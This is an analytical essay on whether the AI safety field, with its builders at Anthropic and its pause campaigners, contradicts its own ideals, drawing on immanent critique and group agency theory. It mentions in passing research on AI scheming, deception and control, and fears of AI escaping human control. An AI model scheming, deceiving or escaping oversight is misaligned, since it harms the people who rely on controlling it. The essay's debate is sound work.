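# Whether a divided field can be charged with contradicting its own ideals: the case of AI safety

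## The charge of contradiction and the objection that AI safety is many groups

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The people who pursue it form a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and companies, with no membership roll or agreed founding text. Some work in universities and non-profit institutes, some lobby governments or protest outside offices, and some work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. People who warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic also founded, funded and staffed companies that build it, and critics persistently complain that AI safety has thereby contradicted its own ideals.

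The charge is that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all started their companies in the name of safety, and that these companies have made the danger much greater. It applies as much to a founder who was sincere but misjudged how one more competitor would affect the pace of development as to one who used warnings about AI to raise money. The critic does not need to argue for a new moral standard, because the charge relies on the one the founders set for themselves.

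The complaint has also reached the news. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when labs warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. The column partly defended the labs because they work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and so are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot yet observe. That may well explain why the warnings are sincere, but it does little to rebut the charge, since a company that knows more about a danger is more responsible for adding to it.

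### A movement as the accused

Some critics bring the charge against AI safety as a whole. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that the field has drawn attention away from the harms AI does now, above all to Black people. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning specialists who share commitments, methods and funding networks. Following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, they trace its ideas to TESCREAL, a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say believers in these ideologies envision both a utopia and an apocalypse, because a machine powerful enough to perfect human life could also end it. Silva and Oduro write that these believers are trying to build superintelligence despite their fear of the apocalypse, and that this fear "animates their quest to develop it first".

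The accusation assumes a single "they" who both fear AI and build it. The passage does mention calls to halt development, but in a parenthesis that describes the halt as temporary. Later, Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, to show that the accused group ranks extinction above every present harm. He is a fair example of that ranking but a poor example of someone whom fear has driven to build first, because he campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

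*Whose Safety?* makes a second charge of inconsistency. Silva and Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Only 28 of these, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. They conclude that the catastrophes the field warns the public about are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. The figure is striking but narrow, because it leaves out interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. These make up 72% of the safety papers, and the study's own definition of safety research covers work that aligns, interprets or secures highly capable systems against such dangers. Silva and Oduro also note that the movement grew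 up mainly outside universities. Conference papers are therefore only one of several possible ways to represent "AI safety", and many of the researchers who wrote them may never have issued a public warning.

### The objection and its logic

The heterogeneity objection is that some factions built labs and others opposed them, so no single party did both. A disagreement between two groups does not mean that either has contradicted itself.

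Even hostile observers agree that the field has no shared creed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that they can find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community" to argue with. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 experts to learn which views in the field were consensus, contested or fringe, reasoning that many of these views exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. A critic who wants to hold AI safety to its professed ideals must therefore first find out which people in the field profess them.

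Two schemas bring out the logic. Let N be an ideal and A an act.

> *One holder.* S professes N. S does A. A goes against N.

> In the *two holders* case, S₁ professes N and S₂ does A. Doing A goes against N as S₁ understands it, but S₂ either does not accept N or reads it in a way that permits A.

Only the first schema describes a contradiction in the everyday sense of people acting against what they preach. The second describes a conflict between two parties, each of whom may be consistent. If some residents of a town campaign against a motorway while others build it, the town is divided, but nobody in it need be a hypocrite. To turn the second schema into the first, a critic needs the further premise that S₁ and S₂ belong to some larger S which professes what S₁ professes and does what S₂ does. Without that premise, it is a fallacy to infer "those who warned also built" from "some members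 warned and some members built". The case looks different if the campaigners' treasurer went to work for the contractor and took the campaign's funds along, which is why it matters who founded and paid for the labs.

The last clause of the second schema matters most in AI safety, because few of the builders reject the ideal of preventing a catastrophe; they interpret it differently. Suppose N is "lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe". Someone who believes that others will build superintelligence anyway, and that a careful company at the front improves the odds, can found a lab and still hold N. Someone who believes that every new competitor leaves less time for precautions will think N forbids founding one. They disagree about a forecast while sharing the same value. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the related quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics,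 calls for a shared vocabulary that would separate empirical disputes of this kind from conflicts of value. The builder's position is weaker if N is the stricter rule "do not build what you cannot control", because a forecast that building improves the odds would not excuse breaking that rule.

A critic can also accept the builders' reading and still make the charge. Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does so in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under his forum name, So8res (2026). He writes that the leaders of AI companies concede a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares admits he is not confident whether that is moral. He argues that anyone who takes it upon themselves to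 build superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic's conduct does not fit its leaders' own worldview. Whatever its merits, this argument has the form of the first schema, with one company as S, so pointing out that other people in AI safety think differently does not answer it.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* has the same narrow target. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) dates the statement to 18 November 2026, before Anthropic's planned initial public offering. The signatories include Soares, Tegmark and the heads of the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI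 and PauseAI. Torres, who helped devise the TESCREAL label, also signed. Critics who disagree about whether AI safety is one movement could thus make the same charge against one firm without settling that disagreement.

### External, internal and immanent critique

The charge of contradiction judges a group by its own standards, which can be done in more than one way. Stahl (2013), in *What is Immanent Critique?*, distinguishes three kinds of criticism. External critique applies a standard that the critic justifies independently of the thing criticised. Someone who argues that no company may impose a risk of death on people without their consent criticises the labs externally, because the argument doesn't depend on what the labs profess. Internal critique checks the participants' behaviour against their own view of themselves. Stahl's example is a foreign-policy establishment whose members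 see themselves as devoted to human rights while their nation's actions show no regard for those rights. Immanent critique also looks for its standards within a practice, but these standards may go beyond both what the participants do and what they believe, so the critic can fault the professed ideal as well as the conduct.

Two arguments from Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, show the difference between internal and immanent criticism. Both concern a society that believes in meritocracy. The internal critic says that the society fails to live up to its ideal, because birth does more than talent to decide who rises. This critic assumes that the society could do better. The immanent critic argues that any society living by the ideal will end up violating it. The ideal holds that work and talent, not birth, should settle people's prospects, and that unequal outcomes are acceptable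 as long as they result from talent. But those who succeed will pass their advantages on to their children, and over the generations inherited advantage will come to count for more than talent, which the ideal forbids. Fraser calls such a norm structurally self-undermining, because adopting it gives rise to violations of it. She offers the claims about meritocracy only as an illustration and does not vouch for them.

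Both arguments have a counterpart in AI safety. On the internal version, the founders of the labs promised to be careful, were not careful enough, and should now keep their promise. On the immanent version, the fault lies in the ideal that a careful party should build the technology first. Anyone who accepts that ideal and distrusts the leading lab has a reason to start another, and each new lab speeds up the race that the ideal was meant to restrain. Anthropic's history fits this pattern, since its founders left OpenAI to start it and have long presented it as the more responsible company. But the immanent critic has to show that the pattern is close to inevitable, and one case is not enough to show that.

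Stahl points to a weakness of internal critique, which is that a mismatch between belief and conduct does not settle which of the two should change. An AI lab could answer the charge of contradiction by giving up its warnings and building as before. This would make it consistent but satisfy few of its critics.

### The factions

Writers divide the field in different ways. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) covered the whole public argument about AI and sorted people by their concerns: far-future dangers, the practical problems of existing chatbots and deepfakes, business revenue, and national security. For the charge of contradiction, the useful division is by what each faction thinks safety-minded people should do about frontier AI.

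One faction builds frontier AI because it believes it can do so more safely than others would. Some of its leaders also support controlling the pace of development. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had issued the most detailed plan of any AI executive for slowing development, with outside evaluators working inside the labs and coordination between companies and governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported "pacing", which he said does not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Meta also builds frontier models, but this contradicts Zuckerberg's stated views less because he is more optimistic about where AI is heading.

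A second faction works on safety inside the labs or close to them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the movement's traditional "inside game", which its members play from research jobs at the labs and posts in government. Joe Carlsmith, for example, came to lead a team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The team investigated a set of hypotheses summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he then took a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

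Those who want a halt include the protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI. Tegmark, in *which side of the ai safety community are you in*, says that people who identify with the AI safety community have increasingly split into two camps, one of which he labels "Race to superintelligence 'safely'". The person who reposted his words on a forum for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) complained that the racing camp has most of that movement's money, power and influence, and had largely stopped identifying as an effective altruist for that reason. People on both sides of the split still identify with the AI safety community, which makes it harder for either side to treat the other as outsiders.

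People disagree about whether those concerned with present harms belong to the field of AI safety. Many of them place themselves in AI ethics and regard AI safety as a rival. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes their main complaint, that a focus on unlikely but enormous risks takes talent, money and attention away from harms already occurring. It also identifies a shared distrust of unrestrained AI development, citing the broad support for a research moratorium in 2023 and the founding of labs such as Safe Superintelligence. The critics who accuse AI safety of contradicting its ideals cite the founding of the same company as an example.

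### What a critic could hold to its own standard

The unit of analysis is the thing a critic measures against its own standard. The five main candidates are a person, an organisation, a funder, a community and a practice.

The charge of contradiction is easiest to assess against one person. Carlsmith's beliefs about the danger and his reasons for joining a lab are both on record, so a reader can ask whether they are consistent. An organisation such as Anthropic has a declared mission and leaders who speak for it, though even a single company can be divided. Axios reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". The company's head of alignment science agreed that AI could kill humanity but stayed in his job. A funder states its ideals but acts through the people it pays, so a critic has to trace where its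 money goes before comparing its actions with its ideals.

The heterogeneity objection is strongest when the accused is a community, such as the one that Silva and Oduro accuse. Nobody has authority to speak for a community, and if Fraser is right that demands of coherence bind only agents, a loose network may be unable to contradict itself. A practice, by contrast, is a settled way of acting, such as responding to a feared technology by founding a more careful company to build it. A critic of that practice must show that it contains a standard of its own, but need not show that everyone who keeps it going believes the same thing.

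## The view that opposed factions disagree and do not contradict themselves

Steven Adler researched safety at OpenAI before he co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," he told Fortune in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI autonomously. Anyone who says that "AI safety" took Anthropic to the stock market has to include these protesters among those responsible.

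Justen describes the same division in *A guide to the AI tribes*, writing that "AI safety is not a monolith". He discloses that he works at a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Justen, people close to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, tend to see Anthropic as a hypocrite, while people close to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as the cautious company that may save the day. One part of the field therefore accuses another of contradicting itself. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* had also turned up more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer expected.

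Some insiders doubt that unity would be good for the field. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, Landau-Taylor criticised the people who warn of AI catastrophe as one movement with one failed strategy. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to the idea of a single movement, arguing that as more people grasp what AI progress implies, they will naturally react in different and partly incoherent ways. The commenter added that it wasn't clear a single plan would be desirable when so much is uncertain. If that is right, critics who complain that the field is incoherent are asking for a unity it may be better off without.

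The objection also draws support from people outside the companies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that AI experts with no ties to big companies are "just as concerned" as those who have them. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent deep learning and began warning the public in 2023, and to employees who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, though refusing could have cost him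 $2 million in equity.

Alexander argues against the theory that companies invented the danger to sell their products, and his evidence against it is strong. It helps less against the charge of contradiction. He gives no separate survey figure for company researchers, so "just as concerned" is a looser claim than the percentages around it. The respondents were also AI researchers, many of whom presumably advance the technology that worries them, and answering a questionnaire doesn't amount to professing an ideal. The survey does establish that the worry extends beyond the labs, so a critic can't discredit it by pointing to how the labs behave.

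### The fallacy of composition

The mistake that the heterogeneity objection detects is the fallacy of composition, which consists in wrongly ascribing to a whole what is true only of its parts. Every player on a basketball team has a mother, but the team doesn't have one. In the case of a divided group, the fallacy runs as follows:

> Some members of G believe P. Other members of G believe not-P. Therefore G believes both P and not-P, and contradicts itself.

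People online have called this mistake the "Goomba fallacy" since about 2024. Heddwen Newton, who writes the language newsletter English in Progress, traces the name to a cartoon featuring Goombas, enemies in the Super Mario games, that went viral in March 2024. The earliest use of the name Newton could find is from 22 May that year. Typically, someone reads two opposed opinions in an online community and concludes that the community is stupid, without noticing that different people wrote them. Newton classed this as an association fallacy, like inferring that a dog must be dangerous because bears are dangerous and both are animals. A reader correctly replied that philosophers would call it a fallacy of composition, since the inference runs from members to their group, not from one member to another.

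Some inferences from parts to whole are valid. If every brick in a wall is red, the wall is red. But a group doesn't believe something merely because some of its members do, and a loose network may not be the kind of group agent that can believe anything.

English in Progress also records a rival name, the "Muhammad Wang fallacy", which a Reddit user proposed. Muhammad is the world's most common first name and Wang its most common surname, but it doesn't follow that Muhammad Wang is the most common full name. Similar reasoning applies to AI safety. Let *p* be the share of people in the field who profess the ideal and *q* the share who helped to build the labs. The share who did both lies between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and the smaller of *p* and *q*. If 60% warned and 30% built, anywhere from 0% to 30% of the field did both. If 70% warned and 50% built, at least 20% did both. Critics who know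 only that many people warned and many built, and defenders who know only that the field is divided, have to find out what particular people did before they can say whether anyone was inconsistent.

### Different holders and different means

Defenders of the field often conflate two replies. The first, the defence of different holders, is that the people who profess the ideal are not the people who built the labs. Adler's remark is an example. The second, the defence of different means, is that the builders share their critics' ideal and disagree only about how to pursue it. An Anthropic spokesperson gave this second defence to Nolan, saying that the company had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially.

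Justen sets out the reasoning behind it, which is that only a company at the frontier can do or apply the research needed to align advanced AI, make voluntary commitments that put pressure on its peers, and alert governments and the public when the technology shows warning signs.

Both defences can be true of a field, because they can apply to different people in it, but they can't both be true of the same builder and the same ideal. If the builder holds the ideal, he can't be defended on the grounds that only other people hold it. If he doesn't, his work can't be defended as a means to a shared end. Someone who says both that Anthropic doesn't represent AI safety and that AI safety has made Anthropic better than its rivals needs to explain who counts as part of AI safety.

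### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith gives an unusually full example of the defence of different means. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on the document that sets out how Claude should behave, because he thought it might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He raises the objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from systems that disobey their instructions, and that better instructions won't help with those. He replies that a system could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions. He also expected to learn how the problems he had written about from a distance look in practice.

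Carlsmith then asks whether anyone worried about AI should work at such a company. The case against is that frontier companies intensify the race, bring dangerous AI closer and may eventually deploy a system that destroys humanity. He tentatively concludes that Anthropic is nonetheless "net positive in expectation". A frontier company is well placed to study and publicise alarming behaviour in its models, share alignment research, establish good industry practices and argue for regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race. He feels worse about the current landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this thought experiment must also include what its staff would be doing instead. He is less sure than he would like to be that the company does good overall.

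His decision doesn't depend entirely on that judgement. He argues that his work at Anthropic could do good even if the company did more harm than good, and he knows people who work at institutions he considers much worse, and their choice seems right to him. He also doesn't think that people who favour restraining AI development must stay outside the labs. A pause gives time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and some of the useful things a lab can do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, make restraint more likely.

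He admits that he puts the probability of the technology destroying humanity's entire future in double digits, and that he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in that outcome. He writes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan, and the most promising one he can describe amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, under extreme commercial and political pressure. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI don't justify the risk of building superintelligence with present knowledge, and the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway.

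Carlsmith considers whether this last premise should lead Anthropic to stop. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor does better by continuing but all would do better if everyone stopped, then perhaps a company should act as it wants the others to act. He answers that some competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so they would not stop if Anthropic did. He still thinks a time may come when the company should drop out alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. In a later exchange about his essay, he said he would accept company shares for now, partly so that he could donate money and partly for his own and his family's security. He acknowledged the conflict of interest, since a decision in favour of safety could cost him a lot of money.

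One commenter on the essay wrote that "it reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections and the answers to them differently. The second commenter's argument is more logical, because a person can consistently believe that the world ought to forbid an activity and that careful people should take part in it until the world does. A supporter of nuclear disarmament could likewise work as a safety officer at a missile base. But Carlsmith's position stays consistent only as long as he has good grounds to believe that others would build superintelligence anyway and that his presence lowers the risk.

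### Where the defence of different holders fails

Dario Amodei has both warned about the dangers of AI and built it. Alexander documents this in reply to the theory that AI leaders invented the danger for commercial reasons. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk strategy with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working on safety at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped the organisations developing AI could be made to cooperate. Alexander reports that Amodei feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid one. In 2021 Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which became another competitor.

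A warning from 2013 can't have been marketing for a company founded in 2021, so Alexander wins his argument with the cynics. But his evidence shows that Amodei feared the race before he entered it. Amodei therefore can't defend himself by saying that the conflicting views belong to different people. He has to argue that he is pursuing the same goal by different means.

The problem extends to employees. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that after Coxon resigned, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. These staff may work on safety and train no frontier models, but they work for one of the companies in the race they warn about.

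Some people on the side opposed to the labs once worked for them or helped them. Adler worked for a frontier lab. Justen recounts that Yudkowsky, now among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010. Whether such people contradict themselves is a fair question, and it also applies to the donors who funded the labs. Some of them may have changed their minds, and it is no contradiction to do something and later come to oppose it. The defence that the conflicting views belong to different people therefore has to be checked for each person. It clears a campaigner who has always opposed the labs, but it can't clear the whole field at once.

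### Whether building lowered the risk

The defence that the factions choose different means turns a question about consistency into one about cause and effect. The builders' defence depends on the forecast that catastrophe is less likely if a given lab exists than if it doesn't. Nobody can observe both probabilities, because only one of the two cases happens.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that Anthropic has probably made things worse. He joined the company in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing the letter. He grants that its founders were sincere and it has made real sacrifices, such as admitting outside evaluators and delaying its next large training run. But he believes it has sped up the race considerably by pushing the frontier forward, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate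 on recursive self-improvement, and helping China through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He also thinks its hawkish view of competitors and of China has hampered cooperation.

This is informed testimony, but it is one person's judgement and includes no estimate of what the other labs would have done in Anthropic's absence. Carlsmith considered the same comparison a year earlier and hesitantly reached the opposite conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach. For someone who thinks they are much harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever company leads.

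If the builders' forecast was wrong, they made a mistake, perhaps a terrible one, but they did not contradict themselves. Zarkesh makes a more damaging point in his letter about why they believe the forecast. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by distrusting whoever would otherwise lead, so thinking better of its competitors would weaken its case for racing. This gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh says he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. If the builders believe the forecast because they need it to be true, it can't excuse them in the way an honest forecast could.

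Anyone who uses this defence also takes on the duty that Soares described, to help change the circumstances that seem to require building. Carlsmith accepts a version of this duty and says that Anthropic should be ready to support efforts to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026 and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. If these accusations are accurate and the company had no good safety reason for what it did, they support Soares's charge against it.

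Changes of policy are harder to judge, however. Zarkesh describes a company that first doubted whether it should do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Carlsmith had already distinguished breaking a promise from giving up a sincere reluctance when circumstances change. The latter breaks no promise, but a reluctance that a company drops whenever it faces competitive pressure offers outsiders little protection.

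### Joint credit and separate blame

Critics have the same reply to both defences. If the field credits AI safety with whatever any faction does well, but blames only that faction for whatever it does badly, then nothing anyone in the field does could count against AI safety. Mechanize's founders made a milder version of this complaint when they said they could find no single text to answer.

The reply has a basis in how people in these circles have talked. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) defended a movement that overlaps heavily with AI safety. He listed its achievements, including founding the field of AI safety, helping to found Anthropic, and developing a method of training models on human feedback that many consider the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. He also complained that opponents of AI took effective altruists for the public relations arm of AI companies,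 while enthusiasts thought they wanted to ban AI research forever. Those two accusations can't both be true of one person, but each may fit some members of a movement that helped to start a lab and also produced campaigners against labs. If the movement counts Anthropic as an achievement, it can hardly disclaim any harm the company causes.

To escape the reply, a defender has to apply the same rule to credit as to blame. If each faction answers only for itself, Anthropic's alignment research and policy influence are the builders' achievements, and campaigners for a pause can't cite them as proof of what AI safety has done for the world. If the field shares the credit, it also shares the blame. A group may fairly claim the acts of its members that it supported and disown those it opposed, provided it opposed them while that could still make a difference. For most of its five years Anthropic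 counted people in AI safety among its closest allies, and most of its early employees came from among them, according to Nolan. Some prominent figures broke with it openly only in the run-up to the stock-market listing. Adler's statement therefore describes November 2026 better than it describes 2021, and Ngo, in *What just happened?*, faults the community for hardly criticising the AI companies until recently.

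Those who rely on different means also have to say what would show that building had been a mistake. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, partly did this in an interview quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's essay. Speaking for himself, he said he would want no part in continuing if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, including whether other companies would stop too or laugh and carry on. He did not think he could set a threshold in advance. Critics can hold him to his answer if the signs are clear, but if they are unclear, a builder can always reply that stopping would have achieved nothing.

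## The view that only an agent can contradict itself

Karnofsky answered for himself, but nobody could have given that kind of answer for AI safety as a whole, because nobody has the standing to say what the field would do if a model showed signs of wanting to cause harm. Fraser gives a reason to think that this defeats the charge of contradiction against the whole field. In her view, only agents are required to be consistent, so a critic may correctly describe a contradiction in something that isn't an agent without finding a fault in it.

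Fraser argues against philosophers who say that capitalism, or bourgeois society, fails by its own norms. Applying her argument to AI safety extends it to a research field, which is far smaller than an economy and has many members who know one another. The extension would fail if the field were more like a club than like capitalism.

### Three requirements

Fraser draws three requirements from immanent critics' own aims. The no-external-standards requirement forbids critics to bring in principles they worked out beforehand by reflecting on justice. They must develop their principles from the contradictions they find in a society, and explain the authority of those principles partly by that society's history. Normative significance requires a verdict that things ought to be different. Showing that a norm is a historical accident, or that it serves an elite, is not enough. Sociality requires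 that critics can reach such verdicts about complex social systems, such as a capitalist economy.

Immanent critics have a motive for ruling out external standards. Someone who says that principles of justice simply exist has to explain how she came to know them. Someone who says that the right principles are those that reasonable people would accept in a suitable situation must already know which situation is suitable. Immanent critics hope to avoid both problems, and to give their audience reasons it will recognise, by starting from norms that people already live under. The charge that AI safety contradicts its own ideals is attractive for the same reasons.

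Fraser argues that no critique can meet all three requirements. Most of her case against combining normative significance with sociality rests on a comparison between a society and a man called John.

### John's rule

John adopts the rule that he should update his beliefs by conditionalisation. This means that when he learns some evidence E, his new probability for a hypothesis H should equal the probability he previously gave to H on the assumption that E is true. Adopting the rule makes John so nervous about updating that he can no longer do it. His rule is self-undermining, because adopting it causes him to break it. An immanent critic might then argue as follows:

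> 1. It is irrational, and so wrong, for John to adopt a self-undermining norm.
> 2. Therefore it is wrong to adopt self-undermining norms.
> 3. A practically contradictory society has adopted self-undermining norms.
> 4. Therefore something is wrong with a practically contradictory society.

Fraser accepts the premise about John but denies that it carries over to societies. John adopts his rule because he aims to follow it. As an agent, he must also not pursue an end while damaging his own ability to reach it, unless he does so for the sake of a competing end. Neither point transfers easily to a social system. Capitalist societies come to be governed by norms of accumulation, but saying that capitalism "aims" at accumulation sounds like a metaphor.

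The critic could reply that a system aims at whatever it produces when it works normally. Fraser answers with the example of a car engine, which normally produces heat and also contains a cooling system that limits the heat, yet nobody would call it incoherent. If AI safety "aims" at warnings and at frontier models only in the sense that it regularly produces both, it is no more incoherent than the engine. The reply also undermines one of the critiques it was meant to save, the Hegelian complaint that bourgeois society promises people a place in the community through work but tends to produce unemployment. If a society aims only at what it normally produces, it can't aim at an integration that it normally fails to provide.

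### The expert panel and the opinion poll

Even if social systems do have aims, Fraser doubts that they do anything wrong by being inconsistent. She supports this doubt with two cases from *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In one, a government asks three experts for advice on global warming. They must judge whether carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels exceed 6,500 million tonnes of carbon a year (P), whether emissions above that level will warm the planet by at least 1.5 °C within three decades (if P then Q), and whether such warming will occur (Q).

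| | P | If P then Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each expert is consistent. The second accepts the emissions figure but doubts its effect, while the third accepts the effect but doubts the figure. But if the panel adopts whatever most of its members believe, it accepts P, accepts that P leads to Q, and rejects Q. Fraser's intuition is that the panel ought not to hold these views together.

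In the other case, a pollster puts the same three statements to ordinary members of the public, and the majority answers are inconsistent in the same way. Fraser sees nothing wrong with this, because as long as each respondent is consistent, nobody has violated any demand of reason.

She attributes the difference to agency. The experts share a substantial project, guiding climate policy, and each takes part intending to contribute to it. The respondents have no common project and may not know that the others exist. If this explanation is right, even the minimal rule against inconsistent beliefs applies only to groups that are agents.

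Intuitions about two cases are limited support for such a general claim, and Fraser admits that she has no conclusive argument that social systems aren't agents. A rival explanation is that the panel's inconsistency might matter only because somebody will act on its advice, but this ends up supporting her explanation. If a government based its climate policy on the poll's three majority answers, the inconsistency would matter, and the fault would lie with the government, which is an agent. The respondents would still be blameless.

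### Three factions in place of three experts

The same table fits a divided field. Let P be "frontier AI carries a serious risk of extinction" and Q be "safety-minded people should not build it". Suppose the field has three factions of equal size. Abstainers believe the risk is serious and that safety-minded people should therefore not build frontier AI. Builders agree about the risk but think it is a reason for careful people to build it. Doubters don't think extinction is a serious possibility, though they would oppose building if they did, and they work on lesser dangers.

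| | P: serious risk of extinction | If P then Q | Q: safety-minded people should not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainers | True | True | True |
| Builders | True | False | False |
| Doubters | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

In this imaginary field, two-thirds warn of extinction, two-thirds hold that such a risk would rule out building AI, and two-thirds nonetheless think that building it is acceptable. An outsider who saw only these totals would conclude that AI safety had betrayed its ideals, even though no faction has acted against its own stated views.

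This can happen even if the factions differ in size. Let *a*, *b* and *d* be the shares of abstainers, builders and doubters, which add up to 1. A majority accepts P if *a* + *b* is more than ½, or equivalently if *d* is less than ½. Similarly, a majority accepts the conditional if *b* is less than ½ and rejects Q if *a* is less than ½. Leaving ties aside, the aggregate is inconsistent exactly when no faction makes up half of the field. If 49% are abstainers and the other two factions share the rest about equally, the field "contradicts itself". If the abstainers then recruit enough newcomers to reach 51%, the contradiction disappears, although nobody has changed their mind. It is hard to regard something that recruitment alone can create or remove as a failure to live up to an ideal.

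The table shows that we can't infer from the field's majority views that any person in it is inconsistent. It is only a model, so it can't show that the real field has three consistent factions. Some people may both warn about AI and build it without any belief that reconciles the two, and no row of the table represents them.

### What makes a group an agent

If Fraser is right, critics must ask whether their target is more like the panel or the poll. List and Pettit offer a test. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that in their book they first set out what agency in general requires and then argue that some groups have it, including companies, trade unions, churches and universities. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) states three conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it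 would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs.

Many groups act together without meeting this test. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan together, but nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A group agent, by contrast, has procedures for pursuing its purposes as circumstances vary. Its members go along with those procedures and accept something, such as a spokesperson's statement or the result of a vote, as settling what the group thinks.

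That voice can't just repeat the majority view on each question, because it would then run into the same problem as the panel. Pettit proposes a "straw-vote procedure", in which the group votes on a question and checks whether the result fits its earlier votes. If it doesn't, the members identify the smallest set of votes that clash and discuss which one to give up. The expert panel could do this before reporting to the government, and might decide to accept Q even though two of its three members had rejected it. The poll's respondents have no way to do this.

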